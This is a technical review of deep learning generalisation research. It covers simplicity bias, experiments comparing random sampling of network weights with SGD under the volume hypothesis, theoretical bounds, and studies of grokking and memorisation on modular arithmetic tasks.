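Much of this theory came after experiments from the late 2010s. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues compared training on real and random data, using fully connected networks with two layers of 4,096 units on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In one test, they trained a fully connected network for one epoch from 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified many examples either almost always correctly or almost always incorrectly. When they replaced the images with noise, the misclassification rate varied between examples no more than expected by chance. Real datasets thus contain easy examples, presumably those that fit a pattern the network learns early.

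They then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as it fitted the random ones. Over the same period, the learned functions became much more complex, as measured by the critical sample ratio. So the networks learned the shared patterns first and memorised the exceptions later, though the two phases overlapped.

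Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early performance a simple model could explain. In one task, they trained a convolutional network to distinguish the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. When the network had become as accurate as the best linear classifier, a linear classifier's predictions accounted for 80% of the information that the network's predictions carried about the true labels. An artificial classifier with the same accuracy but randomly placed errors accounted for 31%. The 80% is somewhat inflated because several linear classifiers do equally well on this task and the researchers chose the one that best matched the network.

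Nakkiran and colleagues repeated the analysis with an 18-layer residual network, using convolutional networks of two, four and six layers as the simpler models. Each simpler model explained nearly all of the large network's performance up to some point in training, after which the large network improved beyond what the simpler model explained. The stages were less distinct for the four-layer and six-layer models. At the corresponding point in training, the six-layer model accounted for 72% of the information, compared with 40% for an artificial classifier of equal accuracy. The number of layers is one possible measure of complexity, and they left open which measure SGD follows.

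### A network that never fits the noise

In these experiments, a network that trained for long enough eventually fit all its examples. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024; ICML 2025) proves that this may never happen. The labels are a linear function of d inputs plus random noise, and the network has two layers and small initial weights. Once the number of examples exceeds a threshold of order d³ log d, the network converges very close to the ordinary least-squares fit, the linear function with the smallest squared error on the training data. This holds at any width, even when other weights would fit every example exactly.

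The reason lies in the first moments of training:

1. While the weights are tiny, each neuron changes direction much faster than it changes size.
2. The direction it turns towards depends on an average over the training examples that activate it. With few examples, different neurons can settle on many different directions. With enough examples the averages become stable, and only two directions remain, one for neurons with positive output weights and one for those with negative output weights.
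3. All neurons of the same sign then point almost the same way and act as one. The network has in effect shrunk to two neurons, which cannot fit the noise in thousands of labels.

Boursier and Flammarion trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on data with five inputs. The network fitted small training sets exactly, but not those with more than around 3,000 examples, even though it had about 60,000 parameters. The share of neurons closely aligned with the least-squares solution rose from 31% with 500 examples to 91% with 5,000. Beyond around 3,000 examples, the error on new data was close to the noise level, which no predictor can beat.

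The theorem needs unusual assumptions about the inputs and the initial weights. The experiment dropped these assumptions, and a few neurons failed to align, so the network fitted the training data slightly better than least squares. The threshold is also very high for a problem with five inputs. Classifiers often fit all their training data, as in the random-label experiment with 50,000 images. Researchers have seen large image-generation models stop short of an exact fit, but Boursier and Flammarion say it is unclear whether the cause is the same.

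### Large initial weights and long training

Whether a network moves from saddle to saddle depends on its initial weights and its activation function. A network with large random initial weights starts far from the states in which it acts like a narrow one, so it generally does not visit the sequence of saddles. At intermediate scales, Zhang, Saxe and Latham found shorter plateaus but still a rough progression from simple to complex. Linear networks that started with large weights of low rank did go through plateaus, so the size of the weights alone does not determine the dynamics. Two-layer tanh networks begin with nearly rank-one weights, as linear networks do, but tanh units with proportional weights do not act as one unit, and these networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general.

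A different ordering applies in the kernel regime, where the features stay almost fixed. The error splits into components that shrink independently, each as e^(−λt), where t is training time and the rate λ is set by the architecture, the initial weights and the inputs. If λ is 1 for one component and 0.01 for another, then when the first has shrunk to 1% of its initial size, 95% of the second remains. Unlike in the deep linear network, the rate does not depend on how large the component is in the target. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes these rates as strongly favouring simple functions in common architectures. Simple here largely means smooth. The tendency to fit the slowly varying, low-frequency parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones is called spectral bias, a term from Rahaman and colleagues (2018).

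Long training can erase the effects of the order in which patterns are learned. In the two-direction example, the network has learned both directions by time 10, and you can't tell from the final function which it learned first. When Arpit and colleagues trained networks on noisy labels, accuracy peaked and then fell.

A pattern learned early can survive later training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, the linear classifier still explained as much of the network's performance as before, even after training error had reached zero. They proved that this can happen in a simple linear model. One input feature agrees with the label in, say, 90% of examples, and each training example also has a private feature that no other training example shares. SGD from small weights fits every example, using the private features to correct the 10% where the shared feature disagrees with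 the label. A new example almost never has any of these private features, so the corrections rarely affect its prediction, and the model is right about 90% of the time, the best possible rate.

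## Separating the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser

Networks with random weights already favour simple functions, and gradient descent adds preferences of its own. When an ordinary training run generalises well, it is hard to tell which of the two is responsible. The most direct way to find out is to take the optimiser away. Random sampling of networks, also called guess and check, does this:

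1. Draw all of a network's weights at random from a fixed distribution.
2. If the network gets every training example right, keep it. Otherwise discard it and draw again.
3. Once there are enough networks that fit, say 100, measure their average accuracy on test data.
4. Train the same architecture on the same examples with SGD from many random starting points, and compare the two averages.

If randomly sampled networks and trained networks do equally well on average, the architecture and the distribution of the random weights explain which functions are selected. If the trained networks do better, the optimiser also contributes. The probability that random sampling returns a particular function f that fits the training data S is P(f)/P(S). Mingard and colleagues used this formula to predict the outcome of training on seven-bit strings.

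When the weights are drawn uniformly from a box, these probabilities are fractions of the box's volume. The volume hypothesis is that weights that generalise well fill most of the volume occupied by weights that fit the training data. If it is true, almost any procedure that fits the data without favouring weights that generalise badly will find weights that generalise well.

Sampling random networks until one fits the training set soon takes too much computation. A function that assigns labels by coin toss fits 16 yes/no labels one time in 65,536 and 32 labels one time in 4.3 billion. Random networks can fit more often than this when the labels follow a pattern, but the number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples. Direct tests therefore use very small training sets.

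### The case for the volume hypothesis

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2020) gave an early hint by comparing 13 ways of training the same convolutional network, two of which used no gradients. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model. Huang and colleagues attributed this largely to the geometry of the loss function, since the optimisers had little else in common.

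Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, named the volume hypothesis and tested it by random sampling. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. In this setting, LeNet can get every training example right and all 10,000 test examples wrong. Yet the randomly sampled networks did much better than linear models, and were about as accurate as SGD networks with the same training loss.

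Comparing only networks with equal losses removes part of the effect that the test is supposed to measure. In a ReLU network without added constants, multiplying a layer's weights by ten changes the loss but none of the answers, so Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer to a standard size before computing the loss. After this rescaling, a low loss roughly indicates a wide margin between the training examples and the decision boundary, and a tendency towards wide margins is one of the preferences that theorists attribute to gradient descent. Most of the randomly sampled networks had higher losses than the SGD networks, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that SGD would do much better if they ignored this difference.

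For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues replaced random sampling with two searches that do not use gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random changes to the best network so far. Both found networks that generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. The researchers noted that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. Such searches need not find solutions in proportion to their volume.

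*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) estimated how often SGD ends with a particular function and how probable that function is under random sampling, for several standard networks and datasets. A tiny fraction of functions had most of the probability in both cases, and even within this fraction the two probabilities correlated strongly. The paper concludes that SGD behaves, to a first approximation, like random sampling and is not the primary source of inductive bias.

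The probabilities with which random sampling and SGD return each function can be strongly correlated even when the two methods differ considerably in average accuracy. Suppose two functions dominate, one 95% accurate and the other 75%. If random sampling returns them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and SGD with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the average accuracy is 81% for random sampling and 89% for SGD. On a scale that spans many orders of magnitude, the two sets of probabilities would look nearly the same. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also object that the estimates rely on an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

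### SGD from smaller starting weights

Peleg and Hein repeated the LeNet experiment with 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks that fitted the images by SGD and 2,000 by random sampling. When they drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and random sampling 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales each layer's weights to its size, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of random sampling hardly changed.

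The scale of the weights affects SGD through the loss, but it doesn't affect random sampling because it doesn't change the network's answers. In a network with five layers, making every weight five times as large multiplies the output by 5^5 = 3,125. A correctly classified training example with a score of 0.01 then has a score of 31, and its contribution to the gradient contains the factor e^(−31), or about 3 × 10^(−14). At this scale, the loss is close to zero as soon as the answers are right, so SGD practically stops there, with the boundary still close to the training examples. The near-equality in the earlier comparison came largely from this early stop.

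Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks found by random sampling, which already fitted the training data. SGD reduced the loss further and improved test accuracy in almost every case. The results looked no different from those of SGD with an ordinary initialisation. So the well-generalising networks that SGD reaches must occupy only a small part of the volume of parameter space that fits the data, at least with 16 training examples.

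A network trained with SGD for only one epoch from standard weights had a normalised loss similar to that of the randomly sampled networks. Even then, SGD produced more accurate networks than random sampling at equal loss.

They then varied the size of the network. If a change affects SGD and random sampling in the same way, it probably acts through the architecture. If it affects only SGD, it acts through the optimiser. They ran this comparison on LeNet, fully connected networks and small ResNets, with at most 32 MNIST or 24 CIFAR-10 images:

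- Wider networks generalised better after SGD. The accuracy of random sampling stayed about the same, apart from a slight rise for the narrowest LeNets on CIFAR-10, and so did the probability that random weights fit the data.
- Deeper networks did worse under random sampling, and under SGD they did worse or no better. Random weights were also less likely to fit the data in a deeper network.

On this evidence, the benefit of width comes from SGD, while the harm from depth comes from the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that random sampling also improves with width when networks are compared at equal normalised loss, but Peleg and Hein showed that this result depends on the normalisation. When they used a measure more closely tied to the distance from the decision boundary, the accuracy of random sampling at a given loss fell as the network became wider.

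Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general. Deeper networks often do better when there is enough data. They suspect that the same would be true of random sampling, but they lacked the resources to test this.

### Estimating volumes on larger training sets

One can estimate how much of weight space each kind of network occupies without waiting for a lucky guess. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, did this with methods from molecular simulation. They treated each weight as the position of an atom and the training loss as the energy. The logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy then corresponds to entropy. At any given loss, a randomly sampled network will most probably have an accuracy near the one with the highest entropy.

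In one test, a convolutional network with 362 parameters learned the ten digits from 250 MNIST images. At a training loss of 0.04, the typical network was about 76% accurate on new images, while networks trained with SGD averaged 68%. Yang and colleagues also found that typical networks did better on house prices, on a two-dimensional spiral with 40 training points and, with a ten-layer ResNet, on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. On polymer data, where they trained only the last part of a language model, typical networks and SGD-trained networks performed about equally well. The version published in 2026 again concludes that networks that generalise take up more of the low-loss space.

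Yang and colleagues checked the MNIST result with an ordinary simulation of the weights moving at a low temperature. Accuracy rose slowly towards 76%, even when they counted only moments with a loss between 0.04 and 0.041, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the training data better. But equal loss may again not be a neutral basis for comparison. They kept the sampled weights within a narrow range, so a low loss requires a fairly wide margin. An optimiser without such a limit can also lower the loss by enlarging the weights.

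The advantage was largest for narrow networks. In a spiral task with 250 training points, it shrank as the width increased and disappeared at a width of 1,000 (about a million parameters). The baseline in that task was Adam, because SGD did much worse.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, set out to explain why these results contradict those of Peleg and Hein. They suspected the size of the training set, and tested networks on 30, 300 and 600 images. Every weight was either +1 or −1, so that measuring a volume becomes a matter of counting: N weights have 2^N possible settings. They sorted the settings into cells according to how many training and test images a network gets right, and used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many settings each cell contains:

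1. Begin with the same estimate for every cell.
2. Flip a few weights at random. If the new network belongs to a cell with a higher estimate, accept the change only with probability (old cell's estimate)/(new cell's estimate). Otherwise always accept it.
3. Multiply the estimate of the current cell by a factor, at first 2.718, which makes a return to it less likely.
4. When the walk has visited all the cells about equally often, replace the factor with its square root and continue. Stop when the factor is almost 1.

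If one cell contains a million times as many settings as another, an unguided walk will visit it a million times as often. To even out the visits, the estimates for the two cells must differ by the same factor, so their ratio gives the cells' relative sizes. Random sampling would almost always return a network from near the largest cell among those with no training errors.

These are the test accuracies for the base model, a convolutional network with about 76,000 weights. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes in ten categories.

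| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

With 30 training images from MNIST, full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step, was 30 percentage points ahead of random sampling. With 600 images, it was 13.5 points ahead. Pakman and colleagues also found that the distribution of test accuracy among networks that fit the training data narrows as the training set grows. They conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

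### Whether dataset size explains the conflict

Pakman and colleagues compared random sampling with full-batch gradient descent and with SGD, using three architectures, two datasets and three training set sizes. Random sampling did worse in all 36 comparisons. In most cases the gap narrowed as the training set grew, mainly between 30 and 300 images, but random sampling was still between 5 and 14 points behind with 600. From 300 to 600 images, the gap to SGD grew slightly in three of the six combinations of architecture and dataset, although SGD's results varied so much between runs that this may be chance.

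Part of the narrowing would also be expected of any two methods whose accuracies both approach 100%. For the base model on MNIST, the ratio of their errors did not narrow: random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. But on Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

Dataset size alone can't explain why the studies disagree. On ten-class MNIST, Yang and colleagues found that random sampling beat SGD by 8 points with 250 images, while Pakman and colleagues found that it trailed SGD by 12 points with 300. Random sampling also did better on the spiral with 40 training points, though that is a much simpler problem. The networks differed far more than the datasets did, with 362 continuous parameters in one MNIST experiment and 76,000 binary weights in the other. Since Yang and colleagues saw the advantage fade as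 networks became wider, network size is at least as plausible an explanation as dataset size.

The binary weights make the result harder to apply to ordinary networks. Gradient descent cannot change a weight from −1 to +1 in small steps, so Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which keeps a separate set of continuous weights and rounds them to −1 or +1 to compute the output. They updated the continuous weights with Adam, which tends to reach different solutions from plain gradient descent. They present the study as a way to isolate geometric effects and do not claim that it models modern large-scale training.

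Pakman and colleagues also object to the volume hypothesis on conceptual grounds. The training data determine which weights fit, but which of those weights generalise also depends on the true rule. For instance, after 64 "yes" labels in the seven-bit problem, random weights favour "always yes" even if the true rule is different. They therefore regard large volumes of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias on simple targets, not as a separate explanation.

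### Theorems about random sampling

For some targets, one can prove that random sampling generalises. Pakman and colleagues summarise an argument that appears in work by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) and by Berchenko (2024). It resembles the bound for a finite class of functions:

1. Let p be the probability that a single random draw computes the true rule. Such a network always fits the data, so random sampling needs at most 1/p draws on average.
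2. A draw with a true error above ε passes the check on m examples with probability below e^(−εm).
3. The probability that random sampling returns such a network is therefore at most e^(−εm)/p.
4. Setting this equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

The bound now depends on 1/p instead of the size of the class, and 1/p can be far smaller. Suppose each weight is −1, 0 or 1 and a network has ten layers of 1,000 units, for about 10 million weights in total. Suppose also that a network of the same depth but only ten units wide can compute the true rule. The large network computes it too if ten units in each layer copy the small network and have zero weights on their inputs from all the other units. This fixes about 10 × 1,000 weights per layer, or 100,000 in total. The other 9.9 million can take any value, so p is at least about 3^(−100,000).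 With a million examples, the bound on the error is 11%. A bound based on the number of functions the large network can represent would be about 1,100%.

Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the argument to continuous weights in *Deep lifts*. With continuous weights, an exact copy has zero volume because every copied weight would have to take one precise value. They instead let each copied weight vary within a small interval, and require that the small network's outputs stay nearly the same when its weights change slightly. If the small network has width w and depth d, and the large one has width W and depth D, the error is at most of order wdWD/n for n examples, up to logarithmic factors. The extra factor d appears because small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer.

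The result also covers wrong labels. If someone corrupts m of the n labels, the large network has to fit them, and the proof constructs a small network that fits them too, using a narrow spike at each corrupted point. The bound is then of order W(wD + m)d/n. For a fixed share ε of wrong labels, it is roughly proportional to Wε. This product is 1 at a width of 100 with 1% of labels wrong, so the guarantee is of little use for wide networks.

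Madhow and Wang call the random choice of weights the "dumbest possible" learning rule, and note that nobody could carry it out in practice. Their theorem shows that good generalisation doesn't always require a helpful optimiser. However, it gives an upper bound on the error of random sampling, and gradient descent could still have a much lower error. The bound also gets worse as the network becomes wider, so it doesn't explain why width helps.

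*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent is sometimes strictly better. The setting is matrix factorisation, with linear or nonlinear units, where gradient descent from small weights tends towards low-rank solutions. Random sampling generalises worse as the factors become wider, and better as their number grows. The effects of size on random sampling thus differ between all three studies that measured or proved them:

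| Study | Setting | Effect of more width | Effect of more depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes, up to 32 images | Almost none | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes, 30 to 600 images, binary weights | Slightly better in most cases | Mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |

Pakman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the particular networks and datasets used. They may be right, in which case we can't safely assume that any of these trends holds for other architectures.

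### What a decisive test would need

A test at realistic scale would need a way to sample networks that fit the training data without drawing random weights until some fit. For 10,000 MNIST images divided into two classes, a bound calculated by Valle Pérez and colleagues implies that random weights fit all the labels with a probability of about 10^(−620). The Wang–Landau method avoids this guessing but is slow. One run by Pakman and colleagues with 600 images took 645 hours, and the algorithm had to evaluate each proposed network on all the training and test images.

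Faster samplers, such as the one Yang and colleagues used, follow gradients through weight space. If such a sampler stops too early, its output still depends on the path it took, and the test then compares two optimisers. The test would need evidence that the sampler's output no longer depends on its starting point. Runs started from SGD solutions and from fits that generalise poorly should end with the same distribution of test accuracy.

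Another approach measures only the volume around individual trained networks, which is much easier. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025), networks trained on 60,000, 6,000 and 600 MNIST images all fit the same 600 images, yet training on those 600 alone never produces networks like the other two. The volume hypothesis would explain this if the networks trained on 600 images lie in much larger regions. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) also concerns the volume of low-loss regions. But the size of one region does not determine how likely random sampling is to find that kind of solution, because a million small regions can have more total volume than one large one.

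The hypothesis must also specify the distribution of the weights. Volume is measured over weights, so two ways of writing the same model can assign different volumes to the same functions. For instance, writing each coefficient of a linear model as the cube of a weight leaves the set of functions unchanged but gives more volume to functions with small coefficients. The natural choice is the distribution from which training starts, with continuous weights and the normalisation and residual connections of current architectures.

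The comparison should use well-tuned optimisers and not be restricted to networks with equal loss. It should also vary the number of examples, the width and the depth one at a time, since existing studies changed several together. It should include more than one optimiser because *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that different optimisers can reach qualitatively different solutions, as SGD and Muon did in the experiments of Dragutinović and colleagues. If two optimisers select different functions from the same data, at most one can match random sampling.

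Test accuracy may also be too coarse a measure. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorise additional noisy data. Networks sampled from the high-entropy part of weight space kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%. Both kinds generalised well before the noisy data was added, so comparing their test accuracy then would have missed the difference.

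## Why a network able to memorise may learn the rule instead

In arithmetic modulo 113, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. A network trained on some of them can fit those by memorising a lookup table, which doesn't help with the remaining sums, or by learning a rule that covers them all. The task is useful to researchers because they can calculate how many bits the table takes up and check whether a trained network follows the rule.

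Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tasks of this kind. Some networks fitted every training example while still performing at chance on new ones, then reached perfect accuracy on the new ones after much more training. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Networks with smaller training sets needed more training before they generalised.

### The rule that networks learn for addition

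Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule from the inside of a one-layer transformer. They had trained it on 30% of the sums modulo 113, using AdamW with strong weight decay. It fitted the training data early but took about 10,000 epochs to generalise. The trained network adds by rotation:

1. It places each number a on a circle, k·a/113 of a full turn from the start, where k is a fixed whole number called the frequency. It represents the position by a sine and a cosine.
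2. It multiplies and adds the sines and cosines of the two inputs, as in the standard trigonometric identities, to get the sine and cosine of the summed angle.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for every other.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

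This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With any single frequency, the right answer would only narrowly beat the best wrong answer, which lies 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.9985 against 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. Removing everything but the five frequencies from the network's output lowered its loss by 70%. Removing only the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry these frequencies raised the loss to 5.27. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would do better, with a loss of 4.73.

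Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its examples and did not use these frequencies. The rotation mechanism gradually formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, although the loss on new sums stayed high. After that, the network shed the memorised answers, and the loss on new sums dropped abruptly.

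*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies in two-layer networks come from. Each hidden unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The paper proves that, during training, the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the unit. A single unit gives a noisy answer, but the noise cancels when the network combines the outputs of many units with evenly spread phases.

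### Why weight decay favours the rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose a reason why training would replace a table that already gives every training answer correctly. Even after all of a classifier's answers are right, larger weights keep lowering its loss by raising the scores of those answers. Weight decay counteracts this by penalising large weights. If two mechanisms in a network both fit the data, training therefore shifts towards the one that produces the same scores with a smaller Euclidean norm of the weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient mechanism.

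A network that memorises needs a larger weight norm with each example it stores, while a network that learns the rule needs the same norm however many examples there are. Memorising should therefore be more efficient with very few examples, and the rule should be more efficient with many. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two are equally efficient.

Varma and colleagues checked this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that nearly all of the output came from the rotation rule. For the same scores, the weight norm rose with the number of training examples in the memorising networks and stayed constant in the others.

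The theory also predicted behaviour that nobody had reported. A network that has learned the rule from the full dataset should go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number. This happened in experiments, where accuracy on new sums fell from near perfect to near zero as the remaining dataset shrank past a threshold. The strength of weight decay had almost no effect on the threshold. The network's capacity stayed the same and it had already learned the rule before the dataset was reduced, so the amount of data determined which solution it kept. Close to the critical size, a few networks ended up with a mixture of table and rule, including one that reached 83% accuracy on new sums.

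Efficiency explains which solution the network ends up with, but the rule appears late only if the network also learns the table faster. Varma and colleagues simulated a competition between a ready-made table and a ready-made rule. When both could grow equally fast, the losses on training and test data fell together, so there was no grokking. They did not explain why real networks learn the rule more slowly.

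### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it depends on weight decay, because networks sometimes grok without it. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay, but *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports modular arithmetic networks that generalised late without it, while their weight norm increased. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent's implicit bias may also favour the rule, and that weight decay adds to this effect.

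Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a simple model that shows one way a network can come to learn the rule instead of only memorising. Each input contains one useful feature, equal to the label times a small number ε, and other features that are pure noise. The model multiplies the useful feature by a product of two weights, so that feature's contribution grows slowly, over a time of order 1/ε. The weights on the noise features adjust much faster and soon fit most of the training labels through chance correlations. With fewer noise features than examples, these weights cannot fit the labels completely, and the remaining error slowly drives the model to use the useful feature. With more noise features than examples, the model can fit every label from noise, and without weight decay its test accuracy can stay at chance.

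Weight decay can even prevent generalisation in this model. With n examples and weight decay λ, the useful feature's final contribution is about 1 − λ/(ε(1 − d/n)), or zero if that is negative. With 400 examples, 360 noise features, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the contribution is zero, so the model never learns the feature.

An experiment on real networks suggests that the weight norm mostly affects how long grokking takes. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), small networks under ordinary training generalised when their norm had fallen to nearly the same value each time. But when the researchers held the norm fixed throughout training, the networks generalised at every value the researchers chose. Fixing the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time the networks needed to generalise. The effect changed in networks with layer normalisation, where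 the size of the weights has less influence on the function the network computes.

### Networks with room for the whole table

Song and Ye measured the speed of memorising and of learning the rule separately, and asked whether the two could predict how large a network must be to grok. Their main task was division modulo a prime, with half of all possible pairs as training data. For the prime 113, the dataset complexity is as follows:

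- There are 113 × 112 = 12,656 pairs, since nothing can be divided by zero. Half of them is 6,328.
- The network chooses each label from 115 tokens, the 113 numbers and two symbols, so an arbitrary label takes log₂ 115, or about 6.85 bits.
- Storing all the labels without a rule therefore takes about 43,300 bits.

Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter with random labels. At that rate, memorising the data takes about 55,000 parameters. A natural guess is that networks above this size memorise first and grok later, while smaller ones have to find the rule.

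Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many widths, with dropout and strong weight decay, for up to 5,000 epochs. They trained each size ten times and counted it as grokking only if every run reached 99% accuracy on the training data before it reached 98% on the test data. The smallest networks learned neither the table nor the rule. For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that did well on both training and test data were, by calculation, slightly too small to store all the labels separately.

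But over a considerable range of sizes, networks large enough to memorise the labels generalised without delay. Modulo 107, for example, storing the table takes about 49,000 parameters, yet a network with 137,000 still had at least one run in ten with no delay.

A network can also divide by rotation. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so division means subtracting exponents, which also wrap around a circle. Song and Ye tested for this in ten networks of about 550,000 parameters, well above the size at which the delay begins. Deleting the four to nine strongest frequencies from the output weights cut median accuracy from 99.5% to 53.4%, while keeping only those frequencies left it at 94.0%. They did not test the smaller networks that generalised at once, so it is less certain that those networks learned the same rule.

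Song and Ye measured a memorisation time and a generalisation time for each network size to predict the size at which delayed generalisation begins. The memorisation time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on a random-label dataset with the same complexity as the division data. The generalisation time is the number it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on division. Both times fall as networks grow, but the memorisation time falls faster. Delayed generalisation begins near the size at which the two times are equal.

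Across the ten primes from 97 to 139, the rank correlation between the size at which the times cross and the size at which consistent grokking begins was 0.988. Grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing. Including the crossing size also improved predictions based on the prime or on the number of parameters needed for the table. The forecast is not fully independent, because the generalisation time and the delay come from the same records of test accuracy.

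### How memorisation time depends on spare capacity

For a network with P parameters and a prime p, Song and Ye fitted these laws, with times in epochs:

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

Here f is the dataset complexity divided by the network's estimated capacity, so f = 0.5 means that the labels would fill half of it. For division modulo 113, the laws give:

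| Parameters | Share of capacity the labels would fill | Memorisation time | Generalisation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55% | 15,000 | 270 |
| 150,000 | 37% | 880 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 28% | 210 | 120 |
| 240,000 | 23% | 100 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 18% | 51 | 79 |

The last row is slightly outside the range of data that the memorisation law is based on. Memorising is probably slower than the first row indicates. Song and Ye trained two networks with about 99,000 parameters on random labels of the same complexity for up to 30,000 epochs, and neither reached 99% accuracy.

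Capacity is necessary but not sufficient for memorising all the labels. A network with fewer than about 55,000 parameters cannot store them all under this training procedure, so if it gets them all right, it must be using some pattern in the data. A network with 100,000 parameters could store them, but filling more than half of its capacity takes so long that it learns the rule first. Once the rule gives the right answers on the training data, little error remains to drive memorisation. Weight decay does not push the network to switch from the rule to memorised labels later, as long as the dataset is above the critical size.

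The threshold depends on the training procedure. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, about 12,000 parameters would be enough to memorise the table. That would widen the range of sizes at which a network has room to memorise the table but learns the rule first.

Song and Ye's scoring method also favours this result. They measured training accuracy with dropout silencing random units, but test accuracy with dropout off. Scoring random-label runs without dropout made memorisation appear 2 to 14 times faster, with the largest difference in narrow networks. Some runs that seem to generalise at once may therefore have memorised first. The scoring method probably does not explain the whole effect. Even if memorisation took one-fourteenth of the 30,000 epochs, it would still take over 2,000, far more than the 270 the law predicts for learning division at that size.

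The delays near the onset are also very short. At many of the sizes that Song and Ye retested, the shortest of the ten delays was one to five epochs, and an epoch is only 13 training steps when the modulus is 113. By comparison, Nanda and colleagues' network took thousands of steps to generalise after fitting its training data. The crossing therefore predicts where a delay first becomes detectable, which may not be where it becomes long.

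### Larger primes and other training settings

Larger primes have larger tables, so a network must be bigger to memorise them quickly. But bigger networks also learn the rule faster. The two laws can therefore be used to predict a prime beyond which memorising never wins. Writing x for 15.5f and setting the two times equal gives

x − 1.11 ln x = R(p),

where R(p) depends only on the prime and falls as the prime grows. The left side is smallest at x = 1.11, where it is about 0.99. Once R(p) falls below that, the equation has no solution, which happens at about p = 168. Resampling the ten primes gave a 95% interval of 149 to 193.

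The prediction was partly right. The range of sizes with consistent grokking narrowed as the prime grew, and at 193, 197 and 199 no tested size had a delay in all ten runs. But Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking above the predicted limit, at 173, 181 and 191. Even at 197, one network had a delay of one or two epochs in eight of ten runs. When they measured the two times directly for primes from 173 to 197, the curves still crossed, contrary to the fitted laws.

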